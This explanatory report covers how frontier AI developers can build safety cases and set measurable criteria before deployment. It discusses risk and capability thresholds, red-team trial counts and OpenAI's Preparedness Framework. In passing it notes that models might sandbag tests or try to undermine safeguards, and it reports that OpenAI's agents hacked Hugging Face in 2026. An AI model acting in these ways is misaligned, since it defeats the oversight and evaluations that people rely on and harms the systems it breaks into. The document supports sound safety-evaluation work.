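# Choosing measurable criteria for an AI developer's safety case before deployment

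## What is a safety case, and which parts of it can be fixed in advance?

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, usually because regulators would not let them operate without one. Since 2024, companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) have begun to adopt the practice. There is no agreement yet on what a safety case for these models should measure, so when a company announces that a new model is safe to release, critics can dispute its choice of tests as well as the results. One proposed remedy is to set the tests and pass marks before any tests are run, though how far that can work depends on what the safety case contains.

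Writers on AI usually borrow their definition of a safety case from British military procurement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-056, 2023) defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting matters a good deal for AI, because a model that people can reach only through a company's filtered website needs a different case from the same model with its weights published for download. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Good test results alone do not meet that burden, because the developer must also explain why they are good enough.

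### The parts of a safety case, on a small example

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Writing for it, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, list three ingredients: a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. An example from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, shows how they fit together. A developer wants to offer a chatbot to the public. Its top claim is that terrorists could not use the chatbot to develop a biological weapon. Testing that directly would be dangerous, so the developer breaks the claim into sub-claims:

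- A red team (people whose job is to attack the system) has worked out how terrorists might use the chatbot, for instance by asking it for a detailed recipe, and real attackers would not do much better.
- A model that fails a certain safe task, the proxy test, could not help with any of those plans. Here the task is to answer more than 50% of a set of questions about bioweapon development correctly.
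- The model fails the proxy test even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on worked examples, and fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will stay incapable for as long as it is on offer, even as users find better prompts or connect it to other software.

Suppose the fine-tuned model answers 38% of the questions correctly. That score is evidence for half of one sub-claim, and the remaining steps from it to the top claim are argument. A sceptic can accept the score and still doubt that quiz results reflect the ability to help in a laboratory, or that the red team thought of everything.

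Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument, because it rests on the model being too weak to do the damage. They expected such arguments to stop working as models improved, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Its developer would then have to argue that monitoring and access limits prevent harm (control), that the model reliably behaves well although it could do harm (trustworthiness), or, further in the future, that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). The metric changes with the argument. For control, a natural one is how often a red team gets past the safeguards. Part of the industry has already moved toward control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on security and sandboxing while it researches new models, because it cannot yet fully rely on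 their alignment.

### Where the practice came from

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965. Other industries adopted them after accidents. The Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988, and the public inquiry's first recommendation was that operators should have to submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations required this from 1992. In 2005 the Ministry of Defence stopped mandating specific processes and asked suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases, which *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton) describes as a gain in flexibility. The results have not always been good. The outsourced safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft "produced a large amount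 of paper", according to Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who investigated the later loss of one of the aircraft.

The idea spread quickly in frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March 2024, AISI made safety cases a research programme the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote versions of them into their safety policies. In September 2026, two months after its AI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", but by November OpenAI was reporting that it had introduced them.

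In 2024, AISI judged that the models of the time lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. For much more capable models, it held that nobody could yet write a full safety case, because every method of measuring or containing them rested on open research questions. It proposed sketches instead, each setting out the argument and evidence that one safety method would need, with guesses where results did not yet exist. AISI expected the evidence to include experiments, mathematical and conceptual reasoning, facts about the company and the deployment, and failed attacks. A failed attack is weak evidence unless the attackers were capable and had a good incentive to succeed, which the developer also has to argue.

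AISI also acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether capable models will try to subvert their safeguards, whether people with AI assistance can supervise models more capable than themselves, and whether formal proofs of safety are practical. In a later post, Buhl and colleagues at AISI said they did not know how to specify the top-level claim, which is a more basic problem. Setting a pass mark early does not solve it, because two people with different top-level claims in mind can agree to the same test and interpret its result differently.

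### Five things to settle before testing

Much of the argument has to wait until the model exists. Five decisions can come earlier, and it helps to keep them apart.

| Decision | What it settles | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Which outcome, how severe, and how probable is too probable | An event that kills 1,000 or more people, at a probability of one in ten million a year |
| Metric | The quantity that the test reports | Share of bioweapon questions answered correctly |
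| Test procedure | Which questions, which version of the model, how much fine-tuning, how many attempts | A sealed question set, run once on the fine-tuned model |
| Pass mark | The value at which the decision changes | 50% |
| Action | What the developer must do after a failure | No release until stronger safeguards are in place |

The harm in the table comes from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the metric and the 50% come from Clymer and colleagues. Both groups offer these only as illustrations. The procedure and the action are made up to complete the example. The example does not show that a score of 50% corresponds to a risk of one in ten million, and deriving a pass mark from a tolerable risk is a substantial job.

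Public documents often fix the top and bottom rows and leave the middle open, as Anthropic's draft US bill of autumn 2026 does. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the risk must be foreseeable and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill specifies the harm and the action exactly. Developers would have to test for serious risks, but blocking a model would depend on a judgement that the risk exists, and two competent evaluators using different tests could disagree.

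OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a similar gap in its pass mark. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to deploy a system with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but that phrase gives no number for "sufficiently".

Clymer and colleagues' example does the opposite. It supplies a metric and a pass mark but doesn't specify what happens to a model that scores 51%. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, which cover reinforcement-learning training and not deployment, fall in between. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set blocking thresholds. The guidelines therefore identify something to measure and a consequence, but each developer picks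 the number.

The action row also involves a choice between acting after a failed test and acting as soon as nobody can rule a failure out. OpenAI did the latter in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company determined that its Astra model *may* have "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the higher of the two levels in its framework, and on that basis alone extended its monitoring to all Astra activity involving tools. A rule that required a confirmed result would not have triggered the extra monitoring.

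### Why the order matters

Suppose five metrics are available for the same danger, and each would wrongly pass an unsafe model 5% of the time. A developer that chooses one metric beforehand has a 5% risk of a false pass. If it instead runs all five and builds its safety case on the best result, an unsafe model passes unless all five metrics flag it. Assuming the metrics err independently, the chance of a false pass is then 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With ten metrics it would be about 40%.

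Tests of one danger tend to share blind spots, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the errors overlapped completely, the risk would stay at 5%, so the real risk probably lies between 5% and the figure that assumes independence. But a developer can also rerun a test, drop questions that look unfair or move the pass mark, and each of these gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. A team that sincerely concludes, after seeing the results, that the fourth test was the fairest runs the same risk as a team that deliberately looks for a test its model passes.

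A developer can also control the error by lowering each metric's false-pass rate. If it remains free to choose among five independent metrics, each needs a rate of about 1% to keep the overall rate at 5%. Requiring the model to pass all five makes a false pass much rarer, but it also holds back more models that are in fact safe. Naming the metric early is easier than either, but a test that passes unsafe models half the time will still do so however early everyone agreed to it.

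Developers also have reason to settle criteria long before the test, while they can still change the model. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases are mostly written after development and amount to the developer saying it could not find a problem. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence. Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI likewise want developers to sketch the safety case during development, so that it can influence choices such as which training data to filter out. Criteria set a week before launch can still delay the launch, but by then the developer has already made most of those choices.

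### Who takes part, and how much the rules prescribe

The developer normally writes the safety case, since it has the model and most of the expertise. An independent evaluator, typically an outside testing organisation, runs its own tests or looks for flaws in the argument. A regulator has legal powers over the developer, which may include rejecting the case. A government testing institute such as AISI has an evaluator's skills but not a regulator's powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI depends on voluntary cooperation. That doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when AISI and the company disagree about the model's safety. Under Anthropic's draft bill, registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the US Department of Commerce,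 which could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge.

A regulator can write the safety measures into law (prescriptive regulation), or it can set a goal and ask the developer to argue that it has met that goal (goal-based regulation). Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, explained the difference with two pieces of British law. In 1862 a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, a prescriptive law required at least two outlets for every seam. The 1984 rules on major chemical hazards, which followed an explosion at Flixborough and a toxic release at Seveso, were goal-based. Operators had to show that they had identified their major hazards and provided adequate controls, but they could choose the controls themselves.

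Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, saw merit in both specific rules and goal-based regulation. Specific rules make duties clear and breaches easy to detect, but they go out of date, cannot cover every situation and may weaken the operator's sense of responsibility. Goal-based regimes vary in strictness. Under the 1984 rules, the regulator could demand improvements but never formally accepted a safety case. Under the 1992 offshore rules, it had to accept the case before work could lawfully begin, and an operator that then departed from its own procedures could be prosecuted.

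Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI favor safety cases for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly and experts have little confidence in any particular list of precautions. They would still add specific rules where the risks are better understood. Clymer and colleagues go further and want regulators to turn safety cases into hard standards wherever they can, for the sake of objectivity. Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are rigid, and that the purpose of a safety case is to fit the argument to the system.

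The objection is strong against a fixed list of tests for every model, but much weaker against agreeing criteria for one model in advance. Under the UK defence standard, a contractor must agree a safety management plan with the Ministry of Defence before any safety work starts, and must later judge the risks against the criteria in that plan. The ministry does not prescribe the methods, tools or techniques, which the contractor has to justify in the safety case. So a regime can be goal-based and still settle its criteria early. It does need another party with the power to refuse, which in defence is the customer. No British body has that power over a frontier AI developer, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first on its list of ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

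## How does a safety goal become a test with a pass mark?

A developer may promise not to help anyone cause a catastrophe, but no test can check that goal directly. Before testing, someone has to decide which outcomes count, work out how the model could contribute to them, set a limit on how likely they may be, and find something measurable that tracks the danger. Safety engineers in older industries follow roughly these steps, and several research groups have now written them out for AI. Every step requires a judgement that measurement can't settle, so two careful developers can start from the same goal and set different pass marks.

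### From an outcome to a scenario

The developer starts by deciding which outcomes are unacceptable. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues count billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths among these. Feakins and colleagues find such a cut-off awkward because a model trained towards a badly specified goal has the same fault whether the result is a nuisance or a disaster. They ask when the fault becomes a hazard, and who decides.

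The outcome also needs limits in time, space and cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that a 12-month window suits a company's planning but would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. US nuclear rules on societal risk consider the population within 50 miles of a plant, but a model sold worldwide can contribute to harm anywhere. Koessler and colleagues would at least ask whether the harm would have happened without the model, and perhaps count only direct effects, which would include an attack by a user but not job losses.

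The next step is hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could lead to the outcome. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes several established methods. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if there were more of some quantity, less of it, or none. In a failure mode and effects analysis, the team asks how each part could fail.

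A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats the system as a hierarchy of controllers that keep a process within limits, and looks for control actions that would let the process exceed them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to AI and derives two rules. Safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. If capabilities exceed safeguards, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model. Neither rule is a test yet, because capabilities and safeguards have no common unit, so someone has to decide what counts as a match.

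The analyst also has to choose where the system ends and when to stop looking. Ziosi and colleagues observe that these methods were developed for bounded, predictable systems, and that AI companies focus more on what a model can do than on its tools, its users' access and its setting. An analyst who draws the boundary around the model alone is unlikely to produce a criterion for the software around it.

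A misuse hazard becomes testable once its attacker, method and target are specified. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, count 560 combinations of these for cyberattacks alone. They keep the ones that past attacks or expected AI abilities make most relevant, add a few novel ones, and drop implausible pairings such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence targets. All later steps depend on this selection because discarded scenarios don't get tests.

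### How much risk is too much

The scenario then needs a limit, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold and define by the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

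These figures give an AI developer limited guidance. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable likelihoods ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. To derive a limit itself, a developer would have to decide how to weigh benefits against deaths, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Feakins and colleagues add that if the harm could include human extinction, its severity looks infinite, so multiplying it by even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk, which would rule out every release. They think ALARP eases the problem, though someone must still judge what is practicable.

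A risk limit also means little unless we know how many scenarios it applies to. US space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. An AI developer that limits the risk of each scenario but not the total can keep adding scenarios and still comply. Ziosi and colleagues report that company frameworks mostly accept risks one at a time and either leave the total implicit or omit it.

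### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies mostly set capability thresholds rather than limits on risk. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it needs stronger safeguards. Ability is easier to measure than risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well their targets are defended. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies seem to consider mainly whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that is, which can make a threshold stricter than necessary. A vague threshold can also be too lax. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that many thresholds do not specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert, so an evaluation that ignores experts can underestimate the risk.

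Koessler and colleagues propose using one kind of threshold to set the other:

1. The company sets a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the yearly probability of a given amount of damage from cybercrime.
2. It builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to the harm and estimates how likely each path is.
3. It uses the risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold unless the company added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

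The company then decides about particular models mainly by testing their capabilities, and uses the risk threshold to explain where it set the pass mark. It can measure harm from both cyberattacks and biological weapons in deaths or dollars, which can help it avoid unknowingly being strict about one and careless about the other.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, developers understand their models poorly, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what the models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A firm limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds and release decisions but not to determine them. This is sensible, although using capability thresholds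 doesn't improve the underlying risk estimate, and a poor risk model will put the capability threshold in the wrong place. It does let the company make the estimate before it has a finished model waiting for release, and outsiders can criticise the estimate before they know which model it will hold back.

### Measuring the danger and the protection together

A capable model behind strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker model with none, so a threshold on capability alone is incomplete. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs two measurements. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the strength of the protection, such as the number of interactions a month in which users get past the safeguards. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold,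 the control indicator must meet its own.

Campos and colleagues give an example, which they label as fictional, using Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity exercises. If a model scores 60% on it, the developer must maintain level 3 on a scale of protection against model theft to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. The rule contains three quantities (the tolerable risk, the capability score and the level of protection), and fixing any two determines the third. A developer could in principle choose its safeguards to suit the model, but Campos and colleagues say there are so few safeguards against the worst risks that developers in practice have to take the level of protection as given and limit capability.

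Connecting a benchmark score to a probability still requires numbers, which Murray and colleagues get from experts. The experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagine a model that can reliably solve it but nothing much harder, and estimate how likely a criminal group with this model would be to complete one step of an attack, such as developing a certain kind of malware. They estimate alone, discuss their answers, and estimate again. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. A simulation then draws repeatedly from these ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly damage.

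Murray and colleagues tested the review of their baseline figures, which describe attacks without AI, by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that the expert was paying attention, but it is much weaker evidence that the other nine were accurate, and no evidence about the harder estimates of what AI adds. Campos and colleagues concede that such links between capability and risk are hard to establish with current methods.

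### A pass mark taken from human scores

The last two steps are to choose a proxy test and set a pass mark. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through both for cyberattacks. Their template is an inability argument, so its top claim is that the model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. They left a numerical limit out of this claim because connecting test results to one would imply a precision that nobody has.

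One approach is to divide attacks into familiar types and novel ones. For the familiar types, a developer starts with the scenarios that demand the least skill, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in others. In one such scenario, the model helps a technically literate non-expert find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The model counts as helping if the non-expert, using it, performs as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next skill tier up.

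The proxy tests are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them. In each exercise, the player proves success by retrieving a piece of text hidden in a practice system. To set the pass mark, evaluators give the same exercises to non-experts and apprentices who have only an internet search to help them, and the apprentices' score becomes the limit that the model must not cross. The template doesn't fill in the scores, but suppose that apprentices solve 12 of 40 exercises on average. A model that solves 11 would be below the limit but too close to it to be reassuring, so a cautious developer might set the pass mark at 8, which leaves a safety margin of four exercises.

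As in the chatbot example, the score supports the top claim only through further claims:

- The evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability (elicitation), and the model did not deliberately underperform.
- The exercises predict success against real infrastructure.
- The apprentices' score marks the point at which the model becomes useful to a real attacker.
- The chosen scenarios cover the familiar attacks that matter.

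Goemans and colleagues list specific reasons to doubt these claims. Safety engineers call such reasons defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the model does badly on. Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals. Skilled attackers, especially governments, may have better data for fine-tuning the model than the evaluators do. The proposed remedies are outside review and a more conservative pass mark, though how much more conservative is again a judgement. Ziosi and colleagues say that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin for changes in the model after testing, weaknesses in the tests and safeguards that fail, but that developers often include none.

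Starting with the easiest scenarios can also miss some risks. A model that can't turn a beginner into an apprentice might still save an expert weeks of work, or let a competent group attack many more targets. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their concept of uplift, how much a model improves a person's chance of success, leaves out the scale and frequency of attacks.

Nobody can write exercises for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer instead shows that it will monitor for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues complain that the template gives no argument connecting this evidence to the claim of no novel risk. They are right that something is missing, since good monitoring shows that a developer would notice an attack, not that the model could not assist one.

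The template dates from 2024, when developers could plausibly say that their models were poor at hacking. OpenAI, at least, would struggle to say so now, because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### A pass mark taken from attackers' time

Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the safety case has to rest on the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) provides such a case for an imaginary developer. Its top claim is that, with safeguards in place, the model adds no more expected harm than a stated number, T. The assumed attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

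The central measurement is time. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get answers from the protected model, and the developer records how much time each member spends for each request that succeeds. Novices will give up if this takes long enough, so the next task is to convert the delay into a change in risk. The formula for yearly risk is

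R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how attackers are spread over the possible amounts of time. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer computes R twice, once for a world without the model and once for a world with the protected model, and the difference must stay below T.

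Safeguards shift *p*(*t*) later in time. If an attacker needs four weeks to get a certain amount of help from an unprotected model, and safeguards add eight weeks, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after twelve. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has no chance of success before getting this help and a 10% chance afterwards, and that 40% of attackers would persist for four weeks but only 5% for twelve. The safeguards then reduce the average chance of success from 4% to 0.5%, even though the help is just as useful to attackers who eventually get it.

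The safeguard test measures only the red-team times in this calculation. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and the chance of success without AI, and dangerous-capability tests inform the estimate for the unprotected model. For the case to hold, the red team must also be at least as capable and motivated as real novices, the requests must be representative, and the model must behave in deployment as it did in the test. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose assumptions that err on the side of caution.

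The developer in their example keeps testing after release, and has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access once the forecast risk approaches the threshold T. To see whether a month is short enough, they simulated a sudden, complete collapse of the safeguards. With their example settings, yearly risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to carry out an attack. That margin disappears for harms that take only days to carry out, which they leave as an open problem.

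### A worked example with invented numbers

A simpler calculation shows how a limit on risk produces a pass mark. All the numbers are invented.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Attempts at a certain attack | 20 a year |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without the model | 1 in 1,000 |
| Uplift: how many times likelier success is with the model's full help | 5 |
| Share of attempts that the safeguards fail to stop | 2% |
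| Limit on successful attacks made with the model's help | 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years |

Multiplying the first four rows gives 20 × 0.001 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.002 successful attacks a year, or one every 500 years. That is twice the limit, so the model fails.

The pass mark for the safeguards is the limit divided by the product of the other factors: 0.001 / (20 × 0.001 × 5) = 0.01. The safeguards may let through at most 1% of attempts. If the developer can't get that rate below 2%, it can solve for uplift instead, and 0.001 / (20 × 0.001 × 0.02) = 2.5. The model would then have to be half as helpful to attackers as it is now. Campos and colleagues describe this three-way relationship, in which the limit and one indicator determine the other indicator.

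The pass mark for the safeguards can change even when the model and its safeguards stay the same. If the estimate of attempts was wrong and the true figure is 200 a year, the pass mark tightens from 1% to 0.1%. A tenfold rise in the uplift or in the unaided chance of success would have the same effect, as would a limit ten times stricter. If there are only 2 attempts a year, the pass mark loosens to 10%.

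Errors can also combine. If attempts, unaided success and uplift are each three times higher than the developer thought, the risk is 27 times higher, and the pass mark should have been about 0.04%. A twofold safety margin, which might look prudent on a test score, would be far too small to cover that error.

The formula counts some attacks that would have succeeded without the model. If the limit applies only to the additional attacks (the marginal risk), the uplift of 5 becomes 4 and the pass mark loosens slightly, to 1.25%. The formula also assumes that the model doesn't affect the number of attempts. But a model may both attract people who would not otherwise have tried and let each attacker try more often, so Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately.

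### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the pass mark is a failure rate below 1%, and none of a red team's attempts gets past the safeguards. How many attempts are needed to conclude that the safeguards pass?

If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when *p* equals the pass mark. Solving for *n* gives

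n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is 299 trials for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by *p*. The tenfold error in the number of attempts therefore makes the test ten times longer as well as the pass mark ten times stricter.

The 95% confidence level means that safeguards with a failure rate of 1% or more would complete 299 trials without a failure at most one time in twenty. This is different from the probability that the safeguards are good enough, which also depends on how good they were likely to be before the trials.

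The test also often fails safeguards that meet the limit. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half of what the limit allows, the chance of a clean run of 299 is only 22%. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A developer might prefer a rule that permits one failure, which requires 473 trials for the same confidence. It has to choose that rule before testing, because planning for 299 clean trials and then extending the test whenever a failure occurs raises the error rate above the advertised 5%.

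The definition of a trial matters even more. In the worked example, the 1% refers to whole attempts at an attack. If each attempt takes two weeks, the minimum in the misuse case, 299 attempts would take one person more than 11 years, and 2,995 would take about 115 years. Asking the model thousands of single questions takes much less work. But the share of questions that get a harmful answer differs from the share of determined attempts that succeed, and an attacker can ask many questions.

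Developers can run fewer trials if they combine the results with expert opinion. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's estimate and update it as results arrive. If experts' prior confidence in the safeguards counted as much as 250 clean trials, another 49 would be enough, though critics would reasonably dispute the figure of 250.

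All of this assumes that trials are independent, but attackers learn from each failure, concentrate on whatever looks promising, and tell one another what works. If each independent attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of the first 1,000 succeeds is 63%. Once the successful attacker has shared the method, the next attempt may be close to certain to succeed.

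Dependence between trials can mislead in the other direction during the test itself. A red team whose members share a background and try similar ideas may learn no more from 299 trials than from a handful of independent ones. A clean record then covers only the approaches that team thought of. With more trials of the same kind, the calculated error will shrink, but the developer will learn nothing about the approaches nobody tried.

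The misuse case also assumes that attempts are independent, but Clymer and colleagues recognise that people will find and share ways past the safeguards after release, so the developer in their paper keeps testing and has a deadline for repairs. Counting trials without a failure before release can still reveal safeguards that fail often, but it can't establish a failure rate of one in 1,000 against people who adapt. A criterion for rare failures must therefore also specify how quickly the developer has to detect and close a breach.

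### Particular hazards or common criteria

Safety engineers and AI policy researchers disagree about where a regulator should begin when writing such criteria. Feakins and colleagues argued in 2026 that criteria should follow from a hazard analysis of the particular system, carried out from the start of development. Their example is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The hazard comes from the training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, finds that refusals are imperfect, and adds further protection. A named person then decides whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these measures.

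On this approach, each stage can have its own criterion: how much dangerous material remains in the data, how often the trained model refuses, and how much harmful output gets past the final layer. A test of the finished model measures only the combined result. The analysis also shows what each criterion is for. A developer that borrows another company's benchmark may measure a hazard that its own product doesn't have and miss one that it does.

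One argument for common criteria is that a regulator overseeing ten developers can't tell which of them is being lax if each uses its own hazard analysis and tests. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that companies' capability thresholds already differ so much that outsiders have trouble comparing them or checking whether a model has crossed one. They warn that without common minimums there could be a race to the bottom. They derive common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse from expected harm, taking into account how the developer releases the model. For AI that automates AI research, they use the observed rate of AI progress instead. Ziosi and colleagues also think more consistent criteria would help regulators and users understand developers' decisions, and cite aviation as an industry where consistency is the norm.

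The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly concerned with different steps. Comparability matters most for the limit on risk, because there is no obvious reason to let one company's customers impose ten times as much danger on the public as another's. Systems differ mainly in the scenario and the test, since a model with downloadable weights and a model behind a monitored website can give the same attacker very different amounts of help. Feakins and colleagues themselves allow for this division when they suggest that AI developers could adapt the safety integrity levels used in other industries, where a risk assessment of the particular system determines which of several standard levels it must reach. Carmakers have a version of this in the international standard ISO 26262.

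The division works well when engineers can show that a particular design meets the common limit. For frontier AI, the worked example suggests that this is the hardest step to support, because estimates of the number of attackers could easily differ tenfold, which would move the pass mark tenfold. A regulator that compares companies' risk estimates may therefore mostly be comparing their assumptions. Anyone can check scores on a common test, but models with the same score can pose quite different risks. For now, the most practical arrangement is probably to require a few common tests alongside each developer's own, and to make developers publish the assumptions they use to derive their pass mark from their limit. Regulators could then at least put the same number of attackers into every company's calculation and see which models still pass.

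## What have developers committed to measure before release?

Frontier developers publish policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share plans to bring out a model's full ability during tests, to test at set times, and to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready. A policy can include all of these plans without stating the score at which a model fails.

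In 2026 OpenAI applied its policy to a model at the highest risk level and then held back the next model, so readers can compare its criteria with its decisions.

### OpenAI's criteria for biological weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a May 2026 companion document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach.

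OpenAI tracks models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability goes on this list only if OpenAI can measure it and the risk it creates is plausible, severe, new with frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Dangers that don't meet these conditions go on a research list, which includes deliberate underperformance in tests (sandbagging) and attempts by a model to undermine its safeguards. Neither has its own capability threshold, but OpenAI says it will allow for both when it judges a model's test scores and safeguards.

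Each tracked ability has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish, using connected equipment, without human intervention |
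| Tests named | Automated tests covering five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent; expert studies where needed | The same two kinds of test |
| Pass mark given | No figure | No figure |
| Safeguards required | Security controls during development; protection against misuse before external release | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
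| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The same |

OpenAI's automated tests include questions about how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. OpenAI also checks whether the model can operate tools, for example to order ingredients online. To approximate a determined attacker, it tests a version that almost never refuses, with the most powerful settings and the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it.

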